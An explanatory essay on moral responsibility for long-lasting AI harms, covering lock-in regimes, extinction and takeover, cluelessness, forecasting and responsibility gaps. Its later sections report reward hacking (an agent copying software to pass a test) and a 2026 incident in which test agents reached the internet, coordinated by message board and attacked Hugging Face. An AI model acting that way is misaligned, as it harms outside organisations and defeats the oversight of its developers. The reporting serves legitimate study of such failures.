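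Their argument starts from the reasons past governments fell: foreigners invaded, leaders grew old and died, new technology favoured new values, and people rebelled. Each of these adds to r. If each has a 0.5% chance of ending a regime in any year, the total risk is about 2% a year and the regime lasts 50 years on average. A regime that eliminated three of the four would last only 200 years on average. To last a million years, it would have to reduce their combined risk to about one in a million a year.

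Finnveden and colleagues think this is feasible. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals, or even an artificial mind that understood them, and use digital error correction to keep the record exact. It could keep copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all. AI systems would do the work that now requires human officials and soldiers, and they would not age. If the institution feared that their goals had drifted, it could consult an unchanged copy of the original system or take a majority vote among many copies. If it also dominated the world militarily and economically, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a serious challenge.

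The storage is the most convincing part. It is less clear that AI systems would keep interpreting the same goals the same way in new situations, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. They also assume that someone has learned how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody has yet done. They are most confident about a society that accepts complete stagnation, since new ideas and technology usually cause values to change. Removing only one cause of change may have little effect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

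The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely to begin within the lifetimes of people now alive. He imagines a dominant government that has an AGI enforce a constitution and command automated police and soldiers. In an earlier paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that leaders with a loyal automated army would need far fewer human supporters. MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely, and that people who design new minds could give those minds whatever values the rulers preferred.

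A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use the time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This breaks the assumption that r stays the same. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade and halves the risk in each decade that follows. Its chance of never losing power is about 81%, whereas if the risk stayed at 10% a decade, it would be certain to lose power eventually.

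MacAskill is right that past upheaval does not prove there will always be more. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. But a regime's leaders would have to keep reducing every important risk, including risks nobody has thought of, and any risk they could not reduce would limit how long the regime lasted. Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing for what is feasible, not what is likely. They think it possible that almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change. The builders of such an institution would have chosen its goals, and how much of the responsibility would belong to the AI's developer is a further question.

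### Extinction

MacAskill disputes the common view that extinction is the one effect certain to last. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth remains habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction may therefore have much less effect on whether there is any civilisation here in the far future than it first appears, perhaps 75% less. Tarsney also counts the arrival of a replacement civilisation as an event that would cancel long-term effects, though he puts its chance at no more than one in a million a year.

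This matters if the aim is to have some civilisation or other, but much less for responsibility. A successor species would not bring back the people who had died, and whoever caused their deaths would have wronged them just as much. Extinction would also leave no human to blame anyone or receive compensation, so any responsibility a developer has for preventing it must be forward-looking.

MacAskill also argues that an AI that took control from humans would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the long-run future would not be empty. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be bad in the long run has to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. The people who lost control of their lives would have a complaint whether or not it was worse.

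### Slow spread and correction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be large but slower and easier to correct. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from the wider adoption of those products. They argue that the later steps take decades because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their factories around production lines.

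Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A sepsis detection tool made by the company Epic did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use clues such as whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make regulators and users cautious. Society can also respond after something goes wrong. American regulators introduced new limits on trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

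Some of their evidence is already old. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours, and use has grown a great deal since then. They may still be right that organisations change more slowly than software. If so, people have more time to notice a mistake before it spreads.

A technology that spreads slowly can still have lasting effects. Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world, and by then refineries and engines had come to depend on it. Electrification was slow too, and nobody has reversed it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, similarly argues that a gradual transformation could still be completely different in kind from earlier ones. The extra time from slow adoption helps only if someone is looking for the harm and has the power to stop it. Henderson was looking for harm from leaded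 petrol in 1925, but he did not have the power to stop it.

By 2026 the disagreement had partly moved from AI's economic effects to its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to a commentator who accepts that AI's economic effects so far look like those of an ordinary general-purpose technology, but thinks that AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas and that governments should be able to restrict what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm and recover from it. In the model, resilience raises r for harmful effects. It should work well against faulty software, which people can replace, but it can do little about an effect that removes the people who would make the repair.

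A different criticism concerns the evidence for the most extreme effects. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which covers extinction and comparable disasters. Hardly any considered the chips, money, data centres and political conditions that advanced AI would need, yet many gave precise figures, which Bareis and colleagues think make speculation look like measurement. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another suggested that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

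This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know r for an AI-run government. Tarsney largely agrees, since he reports results for a wide range of values of r instead of choosing one. The review is less persuasive on the progress of AI itself. It relies on the philosopher David Thorstad, who expected hardware limits and falling research productivity to prevent very rapid growth in AI's abilities. Those limits may still arrive, but in early 2026 METR was already finding that AI models were becoming too capable for its tests. Weak evidence that a harm would last very long leaves its length unknown rather than showing that it would be brief, and an unknown length is enough to make the effect unbounded.

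The table compares the earlier technologies with the ways AI's effects might last. The last two rows describe things that have not happened.

| Case | What the makers knew, or know | How long the effect lasts | Who paid, or would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | That lead is poisonous, from the start | 98 years on sale, then decades in bone and longer in soil | Mostly the people exposed |
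| CFCs | Nothing about the ozone layer until 1974 | Until about 2066 over Antarctica | Manufacturers, customers and rich countries |
| Nuclear waste | How slowly it decays, from the start | At least the million years in the US standard | Electricity customers, then taxpayers |
| Published AI weights | That they cannot recall copies | While people keep copies and have a use for them | Nobody has settled this |
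| AI-enforced institutions | That they may be feasible, though nobody has built one | Possibly millions of years | The people living under them |
| Human extinction | That some experts think AI could cause it | Permanently, for humans | Nobody would be left to pay |

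## Whether effects nobody could foresee count

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman gave an extreme example of an effect that nobody could have foreseen. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Hardly anyone would blame the bandit for the Second World War. Lenman was more interested in whether the bandit acted rightly. According to consequentialism, that depends on all the consequences of his act, so nobody in his position could ever tell.

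Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no adequate ground for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are better or worse than those of an alternative. A developer deciding whether to release an AI agent is clueless about many of its effects, because the agent will change what millions of people do all day, and therefore whom they meet, which children they have and what those children do. If all these effects count, the developer is responsible for far more than anyone could investigate. Excluding them requires some way to distinguish them from the poisoned water.

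### Balanced and conflicting ignorance

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even helping an old lady across the road has enormous effects. It delays both people, who delay others by a few seconds. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to produce a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is partly an effect of helping the old lady.

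Such effects grow over time, because the number of altered conceptions increases with each generation. The good and bad effects also don't cancel out. If an act has N later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will typically be about √N units away from zero, which is 100 units for 10,000 effects and 1,000 for a million. So whether the help turns out well depends almost entirely on things nobody could predict.

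Helping can still be the sensible choice. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. Greaves gives the two stories equal probability, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping, which is the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is.

Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them, and that principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves replies that such puzzles show only that the principle has limits, and that doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret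 a medical trial. Her reply is convincing in the old lady's case, because the stories there come in exactly matching pairs.

The possible good and bad effects that nobody can foresee often don't cancel out. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good for later people and that it would be bad. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments against each other, but that is no reason to give each side exactly 50%. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks it is the real problem.

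Both kinds of ignorance affect an AI release. Nobody has reason to think that releasing the agent will lead to more dictators being born than holding it back would. But the agent may make water plants cheaper to run while leaving fewer engineers who understand them. A developer that knows this may still have no idea which effect will matter more over fifty years.

### The Paralysis Argument

A consequentialist can ignore effects that are evenly balanced. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that most other people can't. Suppose you are driving to rescue five people from the tide, and the only road is a narrow path with someone walking on it. Most people think you may not run her over, even to save five. They must then believe that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against letting it happen, and also stronger than the reasons to help.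 MacAskill and Mogensen combine this belief with the facts about distant effects:

1. Almost anything you do may change which people are later conceived, which makes you a cause of whatever those people do.
2. They will kill some people and save others. You can't predict which, and you have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues.
3. If you go out, you do these distant harms. If you sit still, you only allow whatever distant harms occur.
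4. Harms that you do count for more than equal benefits, so the distant effects of going out count against it overall.
5. There are far more of them than there are effects you can foresee, so they outweigh whatever you went out for.
6. You should therefore do as little as possible.

One example is a drive to the supermarket for milk, which changes who is later born. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so every hundred motorists who exist because of your drive will have about one fatal accident between them. The people who would otherwise have existed would have had about as many, so your drive also prevents about as many deaths as it causes.

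MacAskill and Mogensen think that driving to the supermarket is much like shaking a box that holds an imaginary pair of enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna. The box is sealed, and you don't know how many sides the dice have or who made them. If you shake it, you get a dollar, but you also affect whether someone lives or dies. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. Anyone who thinks that harming is worse than failing to help should refuse to shake the box, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing someone.

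The arithmetic is simple. Let a benefit count as 1 and a harm that you do count as w, where w is greater than 1. An act that causes N benefits and N harms scores

N − wN = −(w − 1)N

If a harm you cause counts w times as much as an equal benefit, and w is 2, an act that causes one of each scores −1, and an act that causes a million of each scores −1,000,000. Even if w is only 1.01, a million of each scores −10,000. Doing nothing scores zero if the harms and benefits you merely allow count equally.

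The score gets worse as N grows, so a developer whose agent reaches a billion people scores far worse than a shopper. This doesn't clearly support Jonas's view that greater power calls for greater restraint, because the argument condemns the shopper too, and MacAskill and Mogensen don't believe that anyone has to sit still. They think the absurd conclusion shows that something is wrong with ordinary morality.

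### Ways to avoid paralysis

Lenman argues that effects which even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee are ordinarily of no moral concern. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how likely an effect has to be before it counts as foreseeable. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and pressing a button would bring you a small benefit but has slightly less than that chance of killing someone. If you then learn that it might kill a million people instead of one, you should reconsider, even though the probability is still below the limit. This is a good objection to any fixed limit, but it does not show that people have to consider harms they have no reason to connect with the act. The shopper has no more reason to connect a death in 2150 with driving to the shop than with staying at home.

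That difference is central to Unruh's reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). Unruh explores the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour did not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. In the formula, w is then 1, so the score is zero however large N is.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar reply because of a case they take from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance with software that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer overall, but buying the ambulance still seems wrong. However, the town knows exactly how the ambulance will kill people, and buying it raises each resident's risk of being killed that way. If that risk counts separately, Unruh's view can imply that buying the ambulance is wrong but that the shopper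 may still go out. Unruh's view also fits the usual version of the foresight condition for blame, which likewise depends on whether the act raised a risk.

The philosopher Richard Chappell discusses another escape in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). Under the doctrine of double effect, the special rule against harming people covers only harms that you intend or use as a means. The shopper doesn't intend the distant deaths and doesn't need them to get the milk. But the driver on the narrow path doesn't need the walker's death either, so the doctrine gives the walker no special protection. It would also give the poisoned town little protection, because developers rarely intend the harm their models cause. Chappell suspects that we object more strongly to harming the walker than to causing the distant deaths mainly because we can see her, which would be a poor basis for a moral rule.

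MacAskill and Mogensen also reject the reply that other people's voluntary acts come between the shopper and the harm, though that reply deserves more attention when people deliberately misuse an AI model.

Another possible reply is that nobody can be worse off because of an act without which they would never have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that most of the people the extra motorists run over would have existed anyway, and that the shopper's drive would take hundreds or thousands of years to affect who everyone is. But a product with a billion users might change most conceptions within a year or two. The developer could then say that the release had not harmed a 25-year-old in the poisoned town, since she would never have been born without it. That seems a better reason to reject this view of harm than to excuse the developer.

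MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to act for the sake of the distant future. The expected benefits of working to prevent human extinction, for example, may be large enough to outweigh the distant harms. But this solution permits only such actions, so to escape paralysis "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They accept that this is extraordinarily demanding.

An AI company might find a rule that permits only acts that improve the long-run future quite convenient. OpenAI, for instance, describes its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Such a rule could favour whoever has the most confident story about the long-run future, unless someone can check whether the story is true.

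### Effects nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody can have good grounds for such a story. He first set out the argument in a series of 2025 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, and restated it in *Cluelessness* (June 2026). Unlike a gambler at a roulette table, who knows every possible outcome, people who want to improve the whole future can describe many outcomes only vaguely, such as "AI takes over", and have never thought of others. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness.

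The argument has three premises. First, you can justify preferring one act to another for the sake of everyone it might affect only if you have grounds to expect that an ideally rational version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred act the higher expected value. Second, if your understanding of the consequences is too vague, you have no such grounds, and you shouldn't hide this by picking an exact number or going with your best guess. Third, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of every act is that vague. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other for the sake of everyone affected.

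Suppose that releasing an agent is worth anything from −100 to +80, depending on which of several equally defensible assumptions you make, and that holding it back is worth 0. DiGiovanni would say that neither choice is better. You also can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because finding a new consequence should change your view of the ones you haven't found. People who try to improve the far future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising plan look bad, and there are probably more to find.

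DiGiovanni thinks we can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate. The argument therefore helps developers less than it might seem to, because they still have a duty not to poison people and can no longer defend a risky release by citing its benefits to future generations.

In August 2026 the forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a separate prize of up to $50,000.

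Elliott Thornley argues that we can still compare some options even if the premises are true. Suppose that option A saves 50 lives if a certain claim is true, option B saves 50 if it is false, and option C saves one life either way. If you have no idea how likely the claim is, you can't say that either A or B is better than C. But if you toss a coin to choose between A and B, you save 25 lives on average, however likely the claim is, so the coin toss is better than C.

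Jesse Clifton, another judge, liked this argument but thought it gave only weak support to the remaining options. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of assumptions but terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton did not want such weak support to override other moral views.

Magnus Vinding objected that DiGiovanni's rule lets a single dissenting assumption prevent any comparison. If an act is worth between −1 and +10,000, the rule does not let us call it better than doing nothing. Vinding would call it better to a high degree. His view is more plausible, but it requires people to know roughly where the range begins and ends, and Clifton doubted that they do.

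In the other second-placed essay, someone writing as Impartial Partially proposes that we consider each person separately and leave out those for whom we can't tell whether an act is better or worse. We should then prefer an act if it is better for someone and worse for nobody among the rest. DiGiovanni praised the essay but doubted that this approach would settle many choices, since even giving out bed nets will probably help some people in the far future and harm others. The approach does suit questions of blame and compensation, because a person who falls ill has a complaint of her own, whatever happens to everyone else.

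Chappell returned to the subject in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), where he agrees that it is often very hard to tell what would be best but denies that it is hopeless. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be a bad idea than that DiGiovanni's premises are true. A commenter replied that a nuclear war might leave the survivors more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement more than the opposite one. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same about any belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future.

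He also proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. This is plausible for saving lives, but less so for new technology. Leaded petrol and CFCs had obvious benefits at first but went on to cause widespread harm.

A different criticism is that people become aware of consequences by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) makes this criticism using simulations in which software agents choose among ten projects of unknown value. The forum user who submitted the essay disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote it. An agent that refused any project it could not show to be better than doing nothing never acted in 300 runs, so it never learned anything. An agent that chose at random among the options it could not rank did about as well as one that used exact probabilities. But when the agents never found out the results,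 choosing by best guess was no better than tossing a coin.

The essay also compares staying with a familiar activity worth 1 a year with trying an unfamiliar one that could either be worth 2 a year or cause a single loss of 50. If you have 100 years to benefit from what you learn, trying it is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 34%, and if you have 500 years, 9% is enough. DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how long we have, and that discovering some new considerations does not mean discovering all those that could reverse the verdict. He also denied recommending inaction. Whether trying is worthwhile depends heavily on how soon people find out the results. A developer may learn within weeks that its agent writes faulty code, but it will not learn what the code does to water plants thirty years later in time to act on it.

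Some people would ignore the problem. Toby Crisford's entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, starts from the idea that if DiGiovanni is right, no choice is better than any other, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. Crisford grants that DiGiovanni has a convincing answer, that we should then choose based on honesty, compassion and other such reasons.

### Harms that people can name

These arguments apply to everyday actions as well as to AI. They apply to a drive to the shop, and a popular new breakfast cereal would also change which children are born. AI may have more of these unpredictable effects, but they are still evenly balanced between good and bad.

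A person's responsibility for a particular harm doesn't depend on the total effects of the act. Someone who poisons a reservoir can't defend himself by saying that one of the victims might have had a grandchild who became a tyrant. He knows no more than anyone else about the total effects, but he could foresee that people would fall ill. Similarly, an effect counts towards a careless developer's blame only if the developer could have foreseen that the release would make that kind of effect more likely. If it could have, its ignorance of the release's other effects doesn't excuse it.

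AI developers can foresee much more of the harm they might cause than the shopper can. The shopper can't describe any way the drive could lead to someone's death, apart from a crash on the way. Before a release, a developer can describe several ways its system could cause deaths, such as through a fault in a plant's control software or instructions that help someone make a virus. Others have described such risks too. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses.

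But a list of possible disasters is easy to write. Whether the list shows what developers could foresee depends partly on how often people who predict the course of AI are right.

### The forecasting record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months debating threats to humanity. The institute compared their forecasts on four questions about AI in the near future with the results in 2025. Three questions concerned standard tests of AI models, and the fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

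Both groups' worst forecasts were about the Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. They had correctly identified something AI might do, but they expected it to take much longer.

A later panel made a similar mistake about something more dangerous. In a study the institute published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level on a test researchers gave it in the spring of 2025. The experts knew what kind of harm to worry about and which AI ability would make it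 more likely, but most thought that ability was at least five years away.

AI researchers' longer-range forecasts have also changed quickly. In 2022, they saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a survey by Grace and colleagues a year later, the date was 2047.

Forecasters agree much less about the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Nobody can check these figures yet, and the institute found that people whose near-term forecasts were more accurate did not have noticeably different views about extinction. A developer can therefore name extinction as a possible effect but has no established figure for its likelihood.

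A more basic limitation is that the record of AI forecasts covers only questions that someone thought to ask. A forecasting tournament on refrigerants in 1930 would have included questions about fires and poisonous leaks, on which CFCs would have done very well, but none about the ozone layer. The record of AI forecasts likewise can't show how many harms nobody has yet thought of, and DiGiovanni's worry about unawareness is most serious for those harms.

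### What a developer can and cannot foresee

It has also become harder to find out what AI models can do now. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A developer that relied on the standard result would have underestimated what the model could do with different software around it, and deployers routinely change that software.

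METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had gone from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. METR also said that these abilities were getting harder to measure. To test a model on a month-long task, someone has to design the task and a way to grade it, and several newer models may have come out by then.

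A developer can still foresee a lot. It knows that people will use a general-purpose agent to write software, that some of it will be faulty, and that some faults will make people ill. It knows that some users will ask for help with crimes. It can also foresee that other people will copy and build on the agent's work, because they have done so with earlier models. As in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, it need only foresee the kind of harm, not where or when it will happen.

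The developer can't foresee how many plants will run the software in thirty years, or what their engineers will know by then. It can predict only roughly when later models will acquire a dangerous ability, and forecasters have tended to expect such abilities to arrive later than they did. It also can't foresee a harm that depends on an undiscovered fact, as the harm from CFCs did. If AI turns out to have an effect like that, the developer will have a good excuse, at least until someone discovers the connection.

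The hardest cases are between these. Suppose that a developer tests a model, finds nothing dangerous and releases it, and the model later turns out to have had a dangerous ability. If the tests were adequate by the standards of the time, the developer has some excuse. But if it knew that the model was too capable for the tests to prove much, its ignorance was partly its own choice, because it could have waited for better tests or released the model to fewer people.

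## Control over learned behaviour and AI agents

Blame requires control as well as foresight. Control is harder to judge for an AI model than for most products, because nobody at the company programmed the behaviour that caused the damage.

### How training produces behaviour

An engineer who writes ordinary control software for a water plant specifies what it will do, such as open a certain valve when the chlorine level falls below a set number. If the wrong valve opens, another engineer can find the faulty line of code. AI developers also write code, but it describes how to train and run the model, not what the model should do in each situation. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, usually many billions of numbers that start out random.

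In the first stage of training, a program gives the model a great deal of text, scores how well it predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts all the numbers in the model in the direction that would have improved the score. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Engineers choose the tasks and the grader, but they don't choose the numbers and can't work out from them everything the model will do.

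Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a model cheats in a fraction p of its attempts at a task and works honestly in the rest. If cheating earns an average score of c and honest work earns h, the expected score is

pc + (1 − p)h

A small increase in p changes this by (c − h) times the increase, so training pushes the model towards cheating whenever cheating scores better. If the task is impossible, h is zero, so training favours any cheat that occasionally fools the grader.

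OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old case in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a more recent case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test and copied the original, and the high score it received made similar behaviour more likely.

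Developers mostly find out what a model has learned by running it. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, but Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything that influences them. A developer can therefore make some kinds of behaviour much more or less common without being able to specify, or fully inspect, what the model will do in a particular case.

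### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines of this sort leave nobody responsible for some of what they do. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires that they can predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator has this control.
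3. A learning machine changes with experience, so neither of them can predict its behaviour, even in principle.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
5. It would be unjust to hold people responsible for those things.
6. The machine can't be responsible for them either.
7. So there is a responsibility gap.

Matthias thought that society would have to either face the responsibility gap or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that, on Sparrow's view, such a weapon is competent enough to excuse the people who built and commanded it, but not to take the blame itself.

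Step 3 is true of particular acts, but people usually need to foresee only the kind of harm to be responsible for it, and developers can often predict the kinds of things their models will do wrong. Step 1 seems too strict if it requires control at the moment of the harm, since that would excuse the driver with epilepsy.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps. Matthias had described one of them, the gap in culpability, where nobody is to blame. A gap in moral accountability occurs when the people involved can't explain what happened and why they acted as they did, and a gap in public accountability occurs when officials can't explain a decision to citizens. A gap in active responsibility arises earlier, when the people who build or use a system don't know what they ought to do to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation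 to do it.

All four gaps could occur in the poisoned town. The developer might not be to blame, its engineers might be unable to explain why the agent wrote the faulty code, the water authority might be unable to tell residents why it trusted the software, and the plant's managers might never have realised that checking it was their job. Better records would help with the explanations but would not by themselves make anyone blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that such gaps can occur with machines that don't learn.

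### The choice to use an unpredictable system

Many critics of Matthias reply that people still control whether to use an unpredictable machine. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until someone presses a button. On a normal day the robots build the car as designed, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. On another day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts instead of stopping. The finished car works but differs from the design.

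Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the second car. But in Calderonio's view the robots didn't decide anything either, because they only ran a program that had allowed them to adapt from the start. A living thing can choose whether to respond to a stimulus, whereas a machine can't object when someone switches it on.

The factory example shows that a human choice causes whatever the machine does, but not that the human controls it. The worker who presses the button may not know that the robots can improvise, and she couldn't interrupt them anyway, since Calderonio's robots keep going until they finish or fail. Whoever designed the factory to work this way seems a better person to hold responsible.

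The reply is stronger if it concerns recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, and we hold that against her. Similarly, if a developer knows its agent may do harmful things it can't predict, and connects the agent to other people's computers anyway, the developer's lack of control counts against it.

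But some unpredictable systems are worth using, and a developer that has tested its system well and restricted what it can reach may not be reckless at all. If harm follows anyway, nobody may be to blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can still have to answer for it. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death and had a duty to guard against accidents, and Kiener thinks that is enough to entitle the parents to an explanation. It would be callous of the driver to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with him.

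If an autonomous lorry kills the child, its engineers, testers and users may all have to answer in this way, so Kiener finds many responsible people where Matthias finds none. Kiener is convincing about explanations and apologies, but this doesn't refute Matthias about blame, because the lorry driver isn't to blame and Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't regard what he describes as genuine moral responsibility.

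### Whether AI creates a special gap

Other critics deny that AI raises a new problem. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, and that these are flexible enough to cover AI. He thinks people can even apply some of them to the system itself by correcting its behaviour, though it is debatable whether that counts as holding it responsible.

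Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who believe in responsibility gaps need to specify more exactly when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. Calderonio lists him among those who deny that there are gaps, while Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, lists him among those who accept that gaps exist but don't see them as a problem. Königs seems to have a good answer to the common fear that the public will lose faith in the law if nobody deserves punishment. Courts can also justify sanctions by their effect on future behaviour.

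Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they are unique to AI. Gogoshin also doubts that our practices of blame are worth keeping, since blame itself often does harm. In Gogoshin's view, the people behind an AI system and their aims matter more than how hard the system is to control.

The word "responsibility" may also create the puzzle. We can ask separately who caused a harm, who has to explain it, who is to blame, who should pay and who must prevent the next one. Each question may have an answer, and something will seem to be missing only if we expect every answer to be the same person. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about whether people are responsible because they have certain abilities, such as control, or because others fittingly hold them responsible. They found no authors who held the second view and also believed in a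 responsibility gap.

These replies make the gap seem less mysterious by offering better vocabulary. But they don't settle whether the developer could have prevented a resident's illness in the poisoned town, which is a question about control.

### OpenAI's test in July 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A developer has more control over a test than over a released model, because it chooses the tasks and can stop the agents.

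OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It expected each agent to work alone on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. It had left out some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability. From July 8, agents left one another messages and reached the internet through an internal service for installing software.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how a grading program would score their work. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

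No person told the agents to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents in training began leaving each other notes on the same internal service in May, and had reached the internet through it by May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed around then. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI removed the agents' access, fixed the weakness it had found and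 resumed testing on July 7, but the managers handling the response did not understand what the messages meant. On July 8, the agents found another way onto the internet. OpenAI did not notice until July 19, eight days after the break-in had begun.

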